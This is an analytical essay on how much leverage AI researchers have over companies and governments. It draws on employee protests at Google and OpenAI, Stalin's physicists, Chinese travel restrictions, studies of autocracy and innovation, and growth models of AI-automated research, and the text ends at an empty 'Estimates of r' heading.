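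AI companies spend much more on compute than on staff. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, or roughly $11 million per employee, though much of this compute serves customers. Staff cost less but can still be the input that is hard to replace.

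The cost of compute matters more for leverage because it limits where a researcher can go. Oil engineers can work wherever there is a well, but a researcher who wants to stay at the frontier needs access to a very large number of chips. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) points out that Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI. They succeeded, but with large investments from Google and Amazon, and later from Microsoft and Nvidia. A researcher who leaves one company usually ends up working for, or raising money from, another owner of compute. There are enough of them to bid up pay, but most of the largest are American, so a single government can regulate them.

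### The follower's option

A ruler who does not insist on having the best AI needs fewer researchers doing original work. Leading companies publish some of their methods, former employees take others to new jobs, and open-weight models are only some months behind the best models.

Copying an AI advance can take only months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI also describes a more direct method, training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch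 AI guesses that this method can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, though the copy may do well on the tests its makers chose and worse on other tasks.

Followers still need capable staff. MiniMax and Z.ai do not spend most of their research compute on final training runs, as they would if copying removed the need for experiments. Denain and Wu warn that three companies are too few to be conclusive. But a follower can work on a far smaller scale. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent 141 million dollars on research compute and Z.ai spent 216 million, compared with OpenAI's 5 billion in 2024. DeepSeek needed about 200 people for a model that alarmed American investors.

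The weakness of this option is low income. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Part of the gap has other causes, such as fewer chips and customers who are less used to paying for software. But a follower sells something that others give away or sell cheaply, so it is unlikely to collect much rent abroad. A ruler who wants AI for surveillance, the army or running ministries does not need that rent and could be content to follow, but one who wants to live on AI exports could not.

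Followers also depend on being able to learn from the leaders. If the leaders stopped publishing, kept their best models for selected customers and found ways to block copying, every follower would need more researchers of its own. Companies can change their policies on openness. Meta, for example, once argued strongly for open models but has since moved towards closed ones.

### Google staff and Project Maven

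Researchers and engineers have used their position to seek changes in company policy as well as higher pay. In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone video, in a programme called Project Maven. After employees found out, about 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned.

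In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other ways. The signatories, about 5 percent of Google's 85,000 staff, had won most of what they asked for.

The concession cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, and Google's parent company had taken in $111 billion the year before, although internal emails suggested that the work might grow to $250 million a year. Google also feared losing AI specialists when competitors were eager to hire them. In the exit, voice and loyalty game, employees find it easiest to win when, as here, they can readily leave and are asking for little.

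After Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies, including the data-analysis firm Palantir, and Maven became a widely used military system. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. The employees had changed what Google did for about seven years, but they had not won a commitment that the company could not drop when it wanted to.

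### The revolt at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board reinstated him and then stepped down. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to all of them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

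No other group of AI workers has won so much so quickly. Almost everyone took part, so the board could not make separate offers to a few of them. If they had left, OpenAI would have had its existing models and hardly anyone to improve them. The threat would have been much weaker without Microsoft's offer to hire them, which meant they could continue the same work with plenty of compute.

The staff were also protecting their own interests. Many expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at 86 billion dollars, and Altman's dismissal put that deal in doubt. Some signed out of loyalty to him or anger at the board's poor explanation, and nobody can separate these motives from the financial one. They used their leverage to defeat a board whose legal duty was to humanity, not to investors.

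This gave the staff no lasting control over the company. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who says that Altman chose the present board and that OpenAI's directors are hardly more constrained than they were in 2023. On paper, a non-profit foundation appoints every director, and one of its committees can veto decisions on safety. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

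### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By 27 February 2026, more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter asking their own leaders to stand with Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would keep its products out of defence contracts. The signatories wanted Google and OpenAI to refuse the same demands.

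The government went ahead that day, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said it contained similar limits, but critics inside and outside the company found the wording weak. A few days later OpenAI and the Pentagon added language against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted the company had rushed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement. In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a court filing.

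The courts have since disagreed over the label, which the government had imposed under two laws. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that on 27 August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the ruling stood.

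So far the government has been able to punish an AI company for the conditions it set without doing itself much visible harm. It could turn to a competitor the same evening, just as the Pentagon had found other suppliers for Maven. The punishment did not ruin Anthropic, whose revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. Anthropic defeated part of the punishment in an independent court, which many countries do not have.

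On 12 June the Commerce Department took a stronger measure, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A June executive order had called the government's review of new models voluntary, but the article argues that the result was a licensing system in practice.

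A government can therefore stop an AI company from selling its best products much faster than the company's researchers could reduce the government's income by leaving. In this case the US government also had very little income at stake. Even at the full federal rate of 21 percent, the tax on Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit would have been about $200 million, compared with total federal revenue of more than $5 trillion a year. The American cases are good evidence of how a government treats AI companies when it relies on other taxes. A government that got half its revenue from Anthropic would presumably have been more reluctant to take the company's best models off the market for 19 days.

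It might also have thought harder about the researchers, but that might not have helped them. It could have taken control of the company or restricted their travel, as China does with some of its own researchers.

### Votes for employees at Anthropic

When Anthropic goes public, it plans to give its employees a limited formal say by issuing them Class E shares, which will have no claim on profits. Anthropic says in its prospectus that these shares will carry votes "only on certain limited matters" and that its seven co-founders will not receive them. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that the shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

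The other share classes give employees little control. The co-founders will jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most questions, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Public shareholders, including employees who own ordinary stock, will divide the other 49.9 percent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board.

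Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule this trust. If so, the founders would need the employees' votes to override the body meant to represent the public, and the employees could refuse. But they could also side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against a board with a similar purpose, and most of them will own ordinary shares that rise in value with the company's profits. Their votes will not let them start anything against the founders' wishes, or give them any power over a government.

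Still, unlike a threat to resign, a vote does not depend on anyone needing the employees' work. If AI took over most research, Anthropic's staff would lose much of their leverage but would keep these votes for as long as they kept their jobs, though they might lose them soon.

### Whether researchers have moved a government

Employees have clearly changed what their employers do. Their greatest success, at OpenAI, was over who ran the company. The Maven protest is the best evidence that they don't act only for themselves. The signatories objected to a use of AI that would harm strangers, and some resigned over it. But Google gave way because it had little to lose, and the government continued the project.

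OpenAI's amended agreement comes closer to a concession by a government. The Pentagon accepted wording that protected ordinary Americans after some OpenAI staff had objected. But many users were also deleting ChatGPT in protest, and the Pentagon had just lost Anthropic as a supplier, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much the employees' objections counted. The change also applies to only one contract, which the two parties can amend again.

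Researchers have also tried to influence legislation. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that month. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects employees who report serious dangers. The employees' support may have helped keep legislators' attention on the issue, but voters, academics and campaign groups helped too, and California could pass such a law only because it has elections and a legislature. The researchers were using political rights they already had and shared with millions of people whose work no AI company needs.

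## Scientists under autocratic rulers: history and statistics

After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, Joseph Stalin decided that he needed an atomic bomb as fast as possible. Only a few physicists in the Soviet Union could design one, and they had no legislature to lobby. Stalin's treatment of them is probably the best-documented case of a dictator depending on scientists, largely thanks to David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

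### What Stalin's physicists gained

Before the Second World War, talent gave Soviet physicists little protection. In November 1937 the secret police executed Lev Shubnikov, who at 36 had made important discoveries in magnetism and low-temperature physics. Stalin became more careful with physicists' lives after he learned of the American bomb project, according to *The life and fate of a Soviet physicist* in Physics Today.

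In January 1946 Stalin met Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear program. Stalin told him that scientists were too modest to notice how badly they lived, according to Kurchatov (1946), *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*. Stalin said the state had suffered in the war but could still let several thousand people live well, and several thousand more live "better than very well", with country houses and cars. At the same meeting, someone questioned whether some leading physicists were working for the good of the country. *President of Stalin's Academy*, a study of the physicist Sergei Vavilov by Kojevnikov (1996), reports that a decree in March 1946 raised research spending and scientists' pay and privileges.

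The physicists also gained some personal safety. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway describes Lev Altshuler, a physicist at the weapons laboratory who openly defended genetics when the party was attacking it. After party officials came to investigate, the laboratory's head, Yulii Khariton, appealed to Lavrenty Beria, the feared security chief who ran the bomb project. Beria asked, "You really need him?" Khariton said yes, and Altshuler kept his job. Beria was asking about L, the value of a loyal citizen to the ruler in the exit, voice and loyalty game.

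In late 1952, Stalin had the leading Kremlin doctors arrested, most of whom were Jewish, but the regime spared the Jewish physicists because it needed them for the bomb. The physicist Rudolf Peierls recalled this in a 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books. Holloway thinks Beria protected his scientists only as long as they were useful.

They could even decline to take part. Andrei Sakharov, who later designed hydrogen bombs, turned down the atomic project twice. Pyotr Kapitsa, a famous physicist on the committee that supervised the project, wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score. Kapitsa left the committee and lost his institute, but Stalin let him live.

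The state's most urgent scientific project brought comfort to a few thousand specialists, but none to the people who did most of the physical work. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction. Even if 10,000 of them had lived as well as Stalin promised, that would have been fewer than 2 percent. Prisoners, who far outnumbered the specialists, dug uranium and put up the building for the plutonium reactor. Holloway found that very few of the miners went free even after serving their sentences.

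### Why physics escaped and genetics did not

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, defeated the Soviet geneticists at a meeting of the agricultural academy in August 1948. Party custom prohibited further debate after such a decision, and Soviet biology took decades to recover. The physicists nearly had a similar meeting. In December 1948 a committee began preparing a national conference for 600 people on the state of physics, and the preparations soon became a hunt for philosophical errors. Physicists at Moscow University, who resented the better-placed institutes of the Academy of Sciences, used the committee's 41 sessions to accuse academicians of "idealism" and, as an antisemitic campaign spread through the country, of lacking patriotism. The conference was due to open on 21 March 1949 but never took place.

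According to a story popular among physicists, Kurchatov saved them by warning Beria that the conference would delay the bomb. Holloway's book accepts the story, but Kojevnikov found no document to support it. He also doubts it because Kurchatov had not yet built a bomb and had little influence, nobody could safely say that correct philosophy might harm physics, and the party's secretariat made the decision with no sign that Beria or Stalin was involved. Kojevnikov traces the outcome to a short note from the head of the propaganda department, which proposed a postponement without naming a new date. He suspects that Vavilov arranged this, but his evidence is circumstantial.

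If Kojevnikov is right, the physicists escaped because of skilful bureaucratic manoeuvring as well as the bomb. But he found that the committee did not accuse people working on the bomb, so that work probably did protect individuals. He thinks that if the conference had met, it would have changed who ran Soviet physics but would not have banned a theory.

Linguistics and genetics weaken the argument that Stalin spared the sciences he needed. Linguistics had no obvious military value, yet in a 1950 article Stalin defended conventional comparative linguistics against a politically fashionable rival and wrote that science could not prosper "without the conflict of opinions and the freedom of criticism". Genetics could have helped feed a hungry country, but he let Lysenko suppress it. A ruler's need for a science protects it only if the ruler believes that the science works. Beria could watch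 a bomb explode, but the harm from bad plant breeding appeared slowly and could have had many other causes.

AI researchers may be more like the bomb physicists than the geneticists, because a ruler can use sales and test scores to check whether a company's models are competitive. Researchers whose work produces no visible result for years would have a weaker claim to protection.

### Sakharov turns to politics

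Holloway argues that by protecting physics, the bomb also protected the nearest thing to civil society under Stalin, because some of the physicists thought and acted as citizens. The historian Mark Edele similarly argues in Australian Book Review that the physicists' funding and intellectual freedom produced dissidents who were used to thinking for themselves. If so, it can be hard to confine scientists' freedom of thought to their research.

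Sakharov is the main example. He began to worry about his responsibility after a hydrogen bomb test in 1955, when he saw birds writhing on the ground with their eyes burnt out. He campaigned for limits on testing and quarrelled with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but kept designing weapons, including the largest bomb ever tested, in 1961. In 1968 The New York Times published in full his essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom. The government removed him from secret work but left him at liberty. He took up human rights and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky. Mikhail Gorbachev released him in 1986.

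Holloway thinks Sakharov's many honours gave him some protection. Yuri Orlov, a physicist without a comparable record in weapons work, founded a group in 1976 to monitor Soviet human rights. A court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. Sakharov could say more than Orlov before the state punished him, and his punishment was milder. But his protection came more from past service than from the state's current need for him, since it had managed without his weapons work for twelve years by the time it exiled him. His protection also did not extend to the people he defended.

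Most weapons physicists never joined him in open dissent, and the state watched even those who stayed quiet in public. *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (Bukovsky Archive, 2017) publishes a secret police report of December 1957 on what agents had heard Lev Landau say about the country's leaders. Landau, a theoretical physicist who had worked on the bomb, kept his post and won a Nobel Prize in 1962. The regime tolerated his opinions as long as he shared them only with colleagues. A ruler would have to grant about that much freedom if researchers needed only to speak openly at work.

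### Prison laboratories

The Soviet state also got inventions from imprisoned specialists. In the *sharashki*, prison laboratories run by the secret police, convicted engineers designed aircraft, weapons and industrial equipment. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* explains that the Bolsheviks distrusted experts educated before the revolution but could not replace them, so they accused these experts of sabotage and put them to work as prisoners.

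The Soviet prison laboratories often produced good work. Andrei Tupolev and his team designed the Tu-2, one of the better bombers of the Second World War, while under arrest. Leonid Ramzin, convicted in a show trial in 1930, developed a new kind of industrial boiler in custody. Leon Theremin invented a listening device that needed no battery. Soviet schoolchildren gave it to the American ambassador in 1945, hidden in a carved wooden seal, and it hung in his residence for seven years before anyone found it. Theremin's device was an original invention, so the laboratories did more than copy foreign designs.

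Specialists who cannot leave may still stop trying. The sharashki, the Soviet prison laboratories, motivated them with better food than the camps provided, the threat of being sent back to a camp, and the hope of release, which Tupolev earned in 1941. This worked best where a commander could check the product, for example by seeing whether an aircraft flew. It is harder to tell whether a theorist has stopped looking for a better idea. Beria had trouble judging even physical evidence. When a scientist showed him a piece of plutonium and pointed out that it was warm, he replied that they could have heated it.

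The arrests also did harm that these successes do not reflect. The secret police executed the director and chief engineer of the rocket institute where Sergei Korolev worked. Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, nearly died in a Siberian gold-mining camp before the authorities moved him to a prison design bureau. His greatest achievements, including the first satellite in 1957, came after his release. The sharashki are strong evidence that coerced specialists can invent, but they give little support to the idea that such specialists invent as much as they would in freedom.

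### Chinese AI researchers

China's government treats leading AI researchers far better than Stalin treated engineers, but it makes it hard for some of them to leave the country. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

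China expanded its controls in 2026. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting, China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year. By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips. Officials had become more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion. China later made Meta undo the purchase. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, so the number of people affected is unknown.

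China's new border rules took effect on 15 September 2026. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail report, says officials can stop people from leaving on suspicion of breaking export or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten "industrial or technological security". ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) says the rules also cover illegal activities that threaten national security. The wording is broad enough to worry people who have nothing to do with AI.

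The government has combined these limits with generous support. In January 2025 it set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Reuters reported in 2023 that a state programme for recruiting scientists trained abroad typically offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Private companies also pay their best researchers very well by Chinese standards.

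Rewards and travel bans work well together for a ruler. Good pay makes people more willing to stay and work hard, while the ban removes the threat of leaving, which they might have used to win political concessions. The high pay is therefore evidence that Chinese companies and officials value these researchers, but not that the researchers have leverage over the state.

A travel ban can drive people away before it applies to them. Bloomberg observed that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving for good. Suppose that a student values a career in China at 100 with freedom to travel and at 80 without it, and a career abroad at 90. The student stays if the chance of a later ban is below 50 percent. If the ban also covers the student's family, lowering the value of a restricted career to 60, the student stays only if that chance is below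 25 percent. To keep such students, the government would have to offer them more or keep the list of restricted people short. It might also stop students from leaving, but then it would lose the benefit of what they learn abroad.

Russia has imprisoned some scientists it clearly needs. Since 2022 its security service has arrested several specialists in hypersonic flight from one institute in Novosibirsk, and courts have sentenced them to long prison terms for treason. Re: Russia's *Velvet Terror* reports that the security services now largely control how the state deals with scholars, although a database of wartime repression lists no more than 30 scholars in prison. Relying on scientists for weapons can make a government more suspicious of them, because it has more secrets to lose.

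### Unrest and facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether repression could lead to innovation in a Chinese industry. They hypothesized that unrest leads police to buy facial-recognition software, which helps prevent further unrest, and that the contracts give firms money and data to develop more products.

They combined three sets of records. The first was a database of news reports containing 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The second held nearly 3 million government purchases, among them 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition firms. The third listed the new software that 7,837 such firms had registered with the government. They then estimated

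AI purchases(i, t+1) = β × unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t) × X(i) + error.

Here i is a prefecture, an administrative area smaller than a province, and t is a quarter of a year. α removes changes common to the whole country, γ removes permanent differences between prefectures, and X stands for local conditions such as income, population and tax revenue. With these accounted for, β measures how much more the police buy in the quarter after an increase in unrest.

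An increase in unrest of 18.5 events a quarter (one standard deviation) preceded an increase in police purchases of roughly 0.7 contracts (about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter, so this was an unusually large wave of unrest.

Unrest and purchases might have risen together for some other reason, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to estimate the effect of unrest. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people protest but should have little direct effect on the police's interest in software. When they counted only the unrest that weather helped to explain, they found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The method fails if weather affects purchases in another way, such as by damaging local finances, but the result hardly changed when they controlled for local income and government revenue.

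The purchases seem to have reduced protests. Weather that usually led to protests had less effect in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Security agencies with more facial recognition also later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This supports Drago and Laine's expectation that AI will reduce rulers' need for people to enforce their orders.

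Beraja and colleagues studied innovation by following firms that won their first security contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of the additional software was for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts, and firms without contracts did not seem to suffer. Winning such a contract also roughly tripled a firm's chance of starting to export, though exports were rare, and the researchers found only 176 export deals among all the firms.

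This is good evidence that repression can fund commercially useful AI, but much weaker evidence about frontier research. The study counts registered releases and major upgrades, most of which Beraja and colleagues describe as small inventions. Facial recognition also suits a police state unusually well because the police hold a large supply of the face images used to train it, but they have no comparable stock of ideas for training a better language model.

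The study also compares Chinese firms with other Chinese firms, so it cannot measure the harm autocracy does to all of them. Suppose a firm would make 20 products a year in a freer country but makes only 10 in China. If a police contract raises its output by half, to 15, the study shows a gain even though the firm still makes fewer products than it would have elsewhere. Beraja and colleagues warn that other harms of autocracy, such as the risk that the state will seize a firm, could outweigh the effect they found.

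### Does democracy or academic freedom raise innovation?

Comparing countries should capture these general harms, but it is hard to do well because democracies differ from autocracies in other ways. They register many more major patents, but they are also richer and can spend more on research. *Does Democracy Cause Innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) used data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010 to compare changes in countries that became democratic with changes elsewhere. It found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or their originality.

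That result weakens the case for democracy less than it seems to. The comparison relies only on countries that changed their political system, so it provides little evidence about the United States or Switzerland, which were democratic throughout. Many of the countries that changed were poor and far from the technological frontier, and some changed during an economic crisis. Their patents may be a poor guide to what would happen if a leading AI country became more or less democratic.

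Academic freedom has a much stronger association with invention. In *Academic Freedom and Innovation*, Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues (2024) studied 157 countries from 1900 to 2015, using experts' ratings of how freely scholars could work. An increase of one standard deviation in academic freedom was associated with 41 percent more patent applications and 29 percent more citations of those patents.

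If both studies are right, what happens in universities matters more than elections do. But the estimate for academic freedom probably includes other effects. Governments tend to crush universities during wars, occupations and purges, which also kill inventors and ruin companies. Experts rating a country's past may also remember its science more fondly if it was successful. And because the rating is a national average, it can't be used to tell which scholars' freedom produced the patents, so a ruler could try to improve it by leaving engineers alone while still policing historians and lawyers.

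The Nazi dismissals of Jewish and politically unwelcome academics from 1933 give cleaner evidence on a narrower question, because the regime did not select academics for dismissal by the quality of their science. Fabian Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared German and Austrian university departments that lost scientists with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the decline lasted for decades. Losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that American patenting rose by 31 percent in the chemical fields in which refugee scientists worked.

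These studies show that scientists can be harder to replace than buildings and that a rival gains when scientists leave. They do not show that the scientists who stayed needed political freedom. A ruler could respond by treating researchers better or, as China has done, by limiting their travel. University departments in the 1930s also needed far less equipment than an AI laboratory does, so losing compute may harm research more than losing buildings did.

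### Frey on central control

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that central control helps a country catch up but harms invention at the frontier. A planner can copy a known technology and improve it step by step. But when nobody knows which approach will work, a country does better if many people can try different ones and find backers for ideas the authorities dislike.

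Frey's main historical example is computing. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and put the first person in space, but it fell behind once progress depended on computers. Its planned electronics city, Zelenograd, could not match Silicon Valley, where engineers moved between firms and started new ones. The Soviet leadership eventually chose to copy IBM's computers instead of developing its own best designs. Frey thinks China now risks the same mistake, because the state favours politically reliable companies and rewards officials for meeting crude targets such as patent counts. He thinks firms without strong political connections, such as DeepSeek, are the most innovative but also the most vulnerable.

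Frey also cites Japan and Western Europe, which did well with coordinated economies after the war but struggled in the computer age. Both were largely democratic, so his argument is about how many independent places a country has to try an idea, and only partly about political freedom. He also criticises the United States, where contracts that stop employees from joining competitors and the power of a few large firms reduce experimentation. If he is right, a ruler who lived on AI income would need competing companies, investors willing to back odd ideas and researchers who can change jobs. Allowing these would be a bigger concession than paying a few scientists well, but a much smaller one than allowing a free press.

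Soviet weapons research counts against a simple version of his argument. Sakharov designed his first hydrogen bomb without any known help from spies, and in 1955 the Soviet Union tested a more powerful type that Holloway believes its physicists worked out for themselves. But they knew what they had to build, and they soon learned that the Americans had built something similar. Central control may suit a project with a fixed goal and an unlimited budget better than it suits a search among many possible products.

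China's recent record is a more serious problem for Frey. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in 2024 that China led in highly cited research on 57 of 64 important technologies between 2019 and 2023, compared with 3 of 64 between 2003 and 2007. Fashionable topics and large national research communities can raise citation counts, but a change of that size is hard to explain as copying. China's months-long lag in AI proves little either way, because its companies can learn from American models but American export controls limit their access to the best chips.

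Frey's evidence about AI is also dated. He argued that making language models bigger was not enough, because after a 10,000-fold increase in scale they still scored only about 5 percent on ARC, a test of reasoning. In November 2026 Mowshowitz quoted results from the test's makers in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a later and harder version. Scale and new training methods both contributed to that progress, and the role of new methods fits Frey's belief in experimentation. But a few very large companies made most of the progress, and he expected such concentration to slow invention.

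### Famous cases and missing ones

People who study science under dictators usually begin with a spectacular success or failure. Coercion looks productive if the example is the bomb or Sputnik, and ruinous if it is Lysenko. Kojevnikov counted hundreds of smaller ideological disputes in Soviet scholarship around 1948 and found that many of them made no difference to research. Tupolev's bomber can be seen in museums, but nobody knows what aircraft the executed engineers would have designed. Sakharov is just as unusual a case, because he spoke out while other physicists lived comfortably and kept their political opinions to themselves.

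Statistical studies avoid some of this bias by including unremarkable firms and countries. They support the histories' finding that an autocracy can, without giving the public political rights, get useful inventions in fields its rulers want to develop. They leave more doubt about whether it can keep producing ideas that nobody has asked for. The academic freedom results and Frey's history of computing suggest that it would struggle, but China's recent research suggests that the disadvantage may be smaller than many Western scholars believed.

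The best example for the hopeful view is Gorbachev, who did extend freedoms to ordinary people. When he freed Sakharov in 1986, he was beginning to loosen censorship for everyone, partly because he thought the stagnant, technologically backward Soviet economy could not recover without the help of its educated citizens. The Soviet Union then had about 1.5 million scientific workers, more than a hundred times the likely number of frontier AI researchers in the world today, and millions of other graduates in jobs that its economy needed. Gorbachev also had less money to spend on avoiding reform, because the price of oil, the country's main export, had collapsed that year.

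## Growth models of research done by AI

Gorbachev needed educated citizens because nothing else could do their work. If AI could do the work of AI researchers, the owner of an AI company might keep its income without them. Several groups have modelled how fast AI would then improve. Most of them wanted to know whether progress would become explosive, but their equations also help show when an owner could manage without people.

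### Research by people

The models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. A stands for algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, the same AI performance takes half as much compute. R stands for research input, which for now is simply the number of researchers. A then grows at the rate

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 52 percent. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29 percent each time A doubles.

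Ideas have become harder to find in many industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI companies have also used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which a developer can do only once.

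With these values of λ and β, a company would need 78 percent more researchers after each doubling of A to keep progress steady. If the industry started with 10,000 researchers, it would need more than 3 million after ten doublings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that A triples every year, which means ten doublings would take little more than six years. No country could train people that fast. But the direction of the effect supports the view that AI income will keep rulers dependent on their citizens. As long as people do the research, a ruler who wants steady progress needs more and more of them, and eventually more than a small elite can supply.

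### Research by AI

Now suppose AI can do everything that AI researchers do. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so with fixed compute, R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

Each improvement adds AI researchers but also makes the next improvement harder to find. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ ÷ β, which is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress speeds up without more people or chips if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

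Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an example in a talk at Anthropic in 2023. A company has one AI researcher, which takes three months to write three papers. The papers double its efficiency, so the company can now run two copies. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months, so progress has sped up even though the work got harder. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress has slowed.

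The table compares a fixed human staff with two cases of research by AI. In every case β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes six months.

| Who does the research | λ | r | Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | Growth rate after ten doublings, compared with the start | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff | Any | – | −29% | 3% | 37 years |
| AI on fixed compute | 0.35 | 0.7 | −10% | 35% | 8.3 years |
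| AI on fixed compute | 0.6 | 1.2 | +7% | 200% | 3.7 years |

If r is 1.2, A becomes infinite after about seven and a half years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that people who use such models expect some limit to prevent this, and claim only that the equation may fit for a while. If r is 0.7, progress slows over time, but AI still becomes about a thousand times as efficient in a little over eight years. A fixed human staff would need 37 years to achieve the same gain.

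The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also works through a case with r at 0.7, but it assumes no duplicated work, so λ is 1 and β is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the one before, compared with 11 percent longer in the table. The first doubling takes one month, since a company could run far more AI researchers than it now has employees. Even though progress slows in this case, AI software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

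### Estimates of r

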